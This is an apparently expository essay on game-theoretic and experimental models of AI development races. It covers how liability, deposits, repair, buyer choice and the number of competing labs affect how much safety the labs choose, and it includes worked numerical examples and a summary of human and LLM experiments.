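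Nobody could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit capital in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. The deposit could be much smaller than 2D. In Tan's formula, the player pays 200 only if the disaster happens, which has a 10% chance, so a guaranteed loss of 20 would deter the player equally.

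So a firm may be able to pay for the expected harm from its product even if it could never pay for an accident. If the law charged the AI company in the earlier example for the expected harm at launch, instead of suing it after an accident, the company would test for 6.9 months and pay $1 billion. But to set the charge, someone would have to know the size of the risk, which tests measure poorly when faults are rare or hidden.

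Tan accepts that a player might still give up the deposit if winning would make it completely dominant, and suggests combining liability with a shared prize. In the example, giving the loser a third of the system's value would by itself raise the deployment threshold to 33.3.

Both measures need somebody to enforce them. The players in Tan's model are states, and *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that no world government exists to coerce them. It instead proposes a voluntary scheme that the participants would fund from the gains of the race.

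### When a disaster would destroy the firm too

The prospect of being destroyed by a catastrophe gives an AI company a reason to be careful even without liability, but only in proportion to its own loss. For the company with $100 billion, that loss is $100 billion, the same as under the worst possible court judgment, so it still tests for 2.3 months.

The company's leaders would presumably care more about their own lives and families than about its assets. If this raised their loss to the equivalent of $1 trillion, they would test for 4.6 months. The expected harm would still be $10 billion, ten times as high as with the best amount of testing, 6.9 months. They would test that long only if they gave everyone else's losses full weight.

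Tan makes the same point about a player that takes full account of its own ruin. Even without a rival, it deploys when V reaches 22.2 instead of 33.3. If a rival is about to take the same risk anyway, the prospect of ruin may not deter it at all.

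## How to write safety into an AI race model

Armstrong and colleagues modeled safety in an AI race as a subtraction from speed. Economists proposed three other formulas in 2026. In the first, safety and speed compete for the same budget. In the second, developers can reduce the danger only by stopping. In the third, safety depends on knowledge that takes time to build up. None of the three includes most of what the product literature found. A small model shows the effect of adding those findings.

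### A budget split between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm limited resources, so that

spending on speed + spending on safety = resources

Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm, but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

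When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects the race to leave it worse off. Dziuda, an economist who co-wrote the paper, told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe hurts firms whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, firms can use the extra resources to increase both safety and speed, so limiting computing power could make a small industry more dangerous.

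The budget rule treats every dollar spent on safety as lost to speed. It can't represent the software company that Harter and colleagues studied, which finished sooner because it made fewer mistakes. Doom is also the only kind of fault in the model, which leaves out defects that buyers notice or developers repair.

### Choosing when to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms advance at the same fixed speed. Each decides only when to stop for good. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. A firm that could count on its rival to stop with it would go on until

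percentage gain in profit from advancing further = hazard rate of a disaster

This resembles Bobtcheff and colleagues' condition for researchers, who publish sooner when they face a hidden rival. Here a possible disaster takes the place of the rival, and it leads the firm to stop.

Competition raises the left side of the equation, the gain from further development. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's product grows in value at a rate of 30% a year while the firm keeps developing it. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at 40% a year. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If a one-year lead instead wins 73% of the market, a firm that is level with its rival also takes customers from it by advancing. This raises the gain from 30% to 80% a year, so both firms continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

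| Market | Firms stop after | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Always split evenly | 1.0 years | 22% |
| A one-year lead wins 73% | Up to 3.5 years | 78% |

The customers are no real gain, since neither firm takes any if both advance equally.

The 3.5-year limit holds only if each firm immediately sees when the other stops. If there is a delay, the first firm to stop loses customers while its rival continues to risk disaster, so each would rather stop second. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium.

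*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, treats technology as dangerous only when it gets ahead of safety research, and lets firms slow down as well as stop. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms went at full speed, and by 10% if both went at half speed, matching the pace of safety research. Both firms are then better off keeping to that pace if racing carries a hazard above 10% a year. Firms race when the hazard is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high, but either can happen in between. A race might therefore restart if the technology becomes somewhat less dangerous.

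In both models, a firm can't make its own technology safer by testing it or improving its methods. Disaster is final, so neither model includes repair. But second place can be profitable, because the firm that is behind keeps earning.

### Safety knowledge that takes time

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, separates the danger of having a powerful system from the danger of building a stronger one:

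hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

State hazard comes from running a system of a given capability, and step hazard comes from training a new one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both. In Gan's example, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. Slower progress gives this knowledge time to build up but also lengthens exposure at each level.

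Gan then asks how much another month of delay must reduce the hazard, added up over the whole period, before labs accept it. Labs that act together accept the month if the reduction exceeds r, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab demands

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab demands 8.25%, 33 times as much as labs acting together. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest comes from each lab counting only a third of the hazard its speed adds.

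The example covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most a year of delay | 30 months | 47% |

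The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that labs in the model would race that fast. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs will do so. It does suggest that a common rule could achieve a lot if the danger is this high and safety research works this well.

Labs in the model can't choose how much safety research to do. When Gan raised every lab's share of computing power for safety research from 5% to 25%, the labs raised the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

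In the model, income from customers doesn't affect the labs' choices, so they get no reward for a better product. The model also leaves out harm to anyone other than the labs.

### A small model

To see what the product mechanisms would change, it helps to have a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each of two labs chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its speed is 1 − τs, where τ is the time cost of safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the two labs' total speed. The winner releases 1 − s faults and earns

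1 − g(1 − s)

where g is the share of the fault costs that it bears itself. The loser earns nothing.

Slightly more safety lowers a lab's chance of winning but raises what it earns if it wins. When both labs choose the same s, the two effects balance at

s = (2g − τ(1 − g)) / (3gτ)

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range.

| Share of fault costs the lab bears (g) | τ = 1 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 2/3 |
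|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The first entry is easy to check. If both labs choose 2/3, each has an even chance of earning 2/3, so its expected payoff is 0.333. If one lab cut its safety to 0.5 while the other stayed at 2/3, it would win 60% of the time but earn only 0.5 when it won. If it raised its safety to 0.8 instead, it would earn 0.8 but win only 37.5% of the time. Either change would lower its expected payoff to 0.30.

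When τ = 1, labs choose no safety if they bear a third of the fault costs or less. They would still choose full safety at g = 1 if τ were 2/3 or lower, so lowering τ can increase safety as much as liability can. A lab without a rival would choose as much safety as it could, because delay hurts a lab in this version only when it has a rival.

Safety falls as more labs compete. At τ = 1 and g = 1, it falls from 0.67 with two labs to 0.60 with three, and approaches 0.50 as the number of labs grows. At g = 1/2, it falls from 0.33 with two labs to 0.20 with three, and approaches zero.

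A lab can gain slightly by visibly committing to more safety. At τ = 1 and g = 1, if it commits to a safety level of 0.70, its rival raises safety to 0.68, and the first lab's expected payoff rises from 0.333 to 0.336. If it commits to 0.80, the rival rises only to 0.71, and the first lab is worse off than if it had made no commitment. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from committing to caution. In Gan's main example, by contrast, rivals don't respond to a small amount of restraint and respond only partly to a large amount.

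### Repair

Suppose developers can fix half of all faults after release, before those faults do any damage. A lab that bore the cost of all its faults now bears the cost of only half, so g falls from 1 to 1/2. At τ = 1, safety falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the lab releases 2/3 faults instead of 1/3. Repair removes half of them, which leaves 1/3, the same as without repair.

The reason is that with τ = 1, a lab's speed equals the number of faults it releases. At the level of safety it chooses, the lab always loses a third of the prize to these faults, so when each fault takes away half as much, the lab releases twice as many. If the repairs then fail, all of those faults (2/3) remain and the harm doubles.

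The kind of harm can change even when repair works. Suppose half of all faults are ordinary bugs that labs can fix, and the other half do permanent damage. Labs hurry more once they can fix the bugs, and this doubles the rate of permanent faults from 1/6 to 1/3. All the faults left after repair are then permanent, compared with half before repair was possible.

When safety slows labs less, repair can increase total harm. At τ = 0.8, labs release 1/6 of their faults without repair. With repair they release 1/2, and 1/4 remain after repair. Repair halves a lab's loss from each fault it releases. Doubling its faults less than doubles the lab's speed, so its gain from another fault falls by less than half, and it releases more than twice as many. Repair does reduce harm when labs have no safety left to give up. At τ = 1 and g = 1/3, they release every fault with or without repair, so repair halves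 the harm.

### A loss that both labs share

In the model so far, the winner's faults harm only the winner. If a disaster hits everyone, though, the loser suffers as much as the winner. To model this, suppose each lab suffers the full harm from the winner's faults. When τ and g are both 1, safety then falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

The loss is the same for the lab that causes it, but the lab can no longer avoid it by losing the race. In Tan's model, such a loss cancels out of a racing player's decision completely, but here it cancels only partly, because a lab's own safety still reduces the damage if it wins.

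With two labs, each now just breaks even. With three, safety falls to 1/3 and each lab expects to lose 1/3. A lab that gave up any chance of winning would expect to lose 2/3 if the other two carried on as before, so all three keep racing. This reproduces Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result that firms will race at a loss when there are enough of them.

But more rivals don't always mean more recklessness. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied players whose unsafe activity threatens all of them if it crosses an unknown threshold. The big increase in danger comes from having two competitors instead of one, and additional players make everyone less reckless. In Gan's model, the effect of adding labs depends on how the danger is counted. If each new lab brings its own hazard, the labs may slow down as their number grows, though the total risk still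 rose in every case Gan calculated.

### When a rival makes products safer

In the small model, a lab without a rival already chooses as much safety as it can, so competition can only lower safety. A fairer comparison gives the lone lab a reason to hurry too. Suppose, as in Cohen and colleagues' model, that a later launch leaves less time to sell the product, so each lab's earnings are also multiplied by its speed. The winner again bears all the costs of its own faults, and τ is 1. A lone lab then chooses a safety of 0.50. Whether a rival raises or lowers that level depends on how buyers choose.

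| What decides who wins | One lab | Two labs | Very many labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Speed × safety | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Competition lowers safety when the fastest lab tends to win, and raises it when buyers can see which product is safer and choose that one. If buyers only pay less for a faulty product, the price cut of q(1 − s) has the same effect as a larger g. It makes both labs safer, but adding a rival still lowers safety as long as speed decides who wins.

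The effect can also reverse if second place pays more than first. Suppose speed decides who comes first, but the loser launches too and earns a fixed multiple of what it would have earned as the winner. If the multiple is one half, two labs each choose a safety of 0.46. If it is one, they choose 0.50, as a lone lab would. If it is two, as it might be in a maturation equilibrium, they choose 0.55.

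*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds another reason to come second, because a follower can learn from the leader's accident. Suppose two labs' systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and there is a 20% chance that they are unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each of two periods. An unsafe one loses 5 and then has to be withdrawn. If both labs launch at once, they split these amounts equally, and each has an expected payoff of 0.30. A lab that waits while its rival launches finds out whether its own system is safe.

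If the leader then keeps 60% of the market, a lab that waits can expect 0.32, so waiting is better. If the leader keeps 70%, waiting yields only 0.24, so the lab should launch at once. A small difference in customer loyalty can therefore decide whether the labs race. Choi and colleagues find that competition can also lead to fewer early launches than would be best for the firms, because each hopes the other will take the risk. Learning this way is possible only if society survives the first accident and the product can be withdrawn.

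### Rework, better methods and harm to outsiders

The rule "speed = 1 − τs" is linear, but in the models of overlapping work, each further week saved caused more rework than the last. If faults grow with the square of speed instead, two labs in the original model choose a safety of 0.80 at g = 1, 0.60 at g = 1/2 and 0.40 at g = 1/3. Labs keep more safety than under the linear rule because the last bit of speed adds so many faults, but having a rival still lowers the safety they choose.

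Rework before launch sets a minimum on the safety that labs will choose. Suppose skipping too many tests slows a lab down, so that its speed at safety level s is 4s(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1/2. Even labs that bear none of the fault costs will then choose 1/2 instead of 0, but they have no reason to go higher.

An investment in better methods lowers τ. In the version where time is short for everyone, cutting τ from 1 to 2/3 raises safety from 0.50 to 0.75 for a lone lab and from 0.40 to 0.60 for each of two racing labs. This reduction is worth 0.125 to the lone lab but only 0.06 to a racing lab, which expects to win half the time. If the investment costs 0.10, only the lone lab makes it, and the gap in safety widens from 0.10 to 0.35. Competition would raise safety only if pressure from a rival made a lab adopt methods it had neglected, perhaps because its managers weren't looking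 for them. If both racing labs adopted the better methods, each would have a safety of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a lone lab without them.

External harm affects public welfare but not the labs' choices, unless liability adds it to their payoffs by raising g. In Choi and colleagues' model, the right liability for a single firm is less than the full harm, because the firm doesn't receive all the benefits of its product either. If an unsafe system does damage of 30, and a safe one is worth twice as much to consumers as to the firm, the firm should pay 10. Charging it for the whole damage would make it launch too late.

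| Product mechanism | Change to the small model | What happens to the effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay less for faults | The prize also falls by q(1 − s) | Changes in size |
| Buyers choose the safer product | The chance of winning rises with s | Can change sign |
| Follower's option | The loser earns a fraction of the winner's prize | Shrinks, and changes sign if second place pays more |
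| Convex rework | Faults rise with the square of speed | Changes in size |
| Rework before launch | Speed is highest at a middle level of s | Changes in size, because safety has a floor |
| Repair | Only unrepaired faults cost the lab money | Changes in size |
| Better methods | The lab can pay to lower τ | Changes in size, or in sign if only a rival prompts the investment |
| External harm | Extra damage outside the labs' payoffs | No change in safety, but the public may lose where firms and customers gain |

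### An experiment with people

These models all assume that labs calculate their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave with similar payoffs, analysing the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they were tied.

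Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Those who took more risks in a separate gambling task weren't more likely to choose unsafe development either.

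The payoffs may explain part of the first result. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose safe development get 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum setback risk is 90%, one unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 10%, so the player expects about 99 points. The maximum matters much more to players who always choose unsafe development. Two such players expect 61 points each when it is 10%, but only 7 when it is 90%.

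The opponent's last choice seemed to matter more. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This agrees with the small model, in which a lab becomes less careful when its rival does.

The effect that gave the paper its title is less certain. When both players had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded each player's first move. When a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent had played safe, the estimated odds rose slightly with the player's lead. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

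Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. To test the rest of the theory, an experiment would need a group without rivals and another in which an accident harms every player.

AI models may not be good substitutes for human participants in such experiments. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated payoffs. Relabelling the answers could change the models' choices, and in races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.
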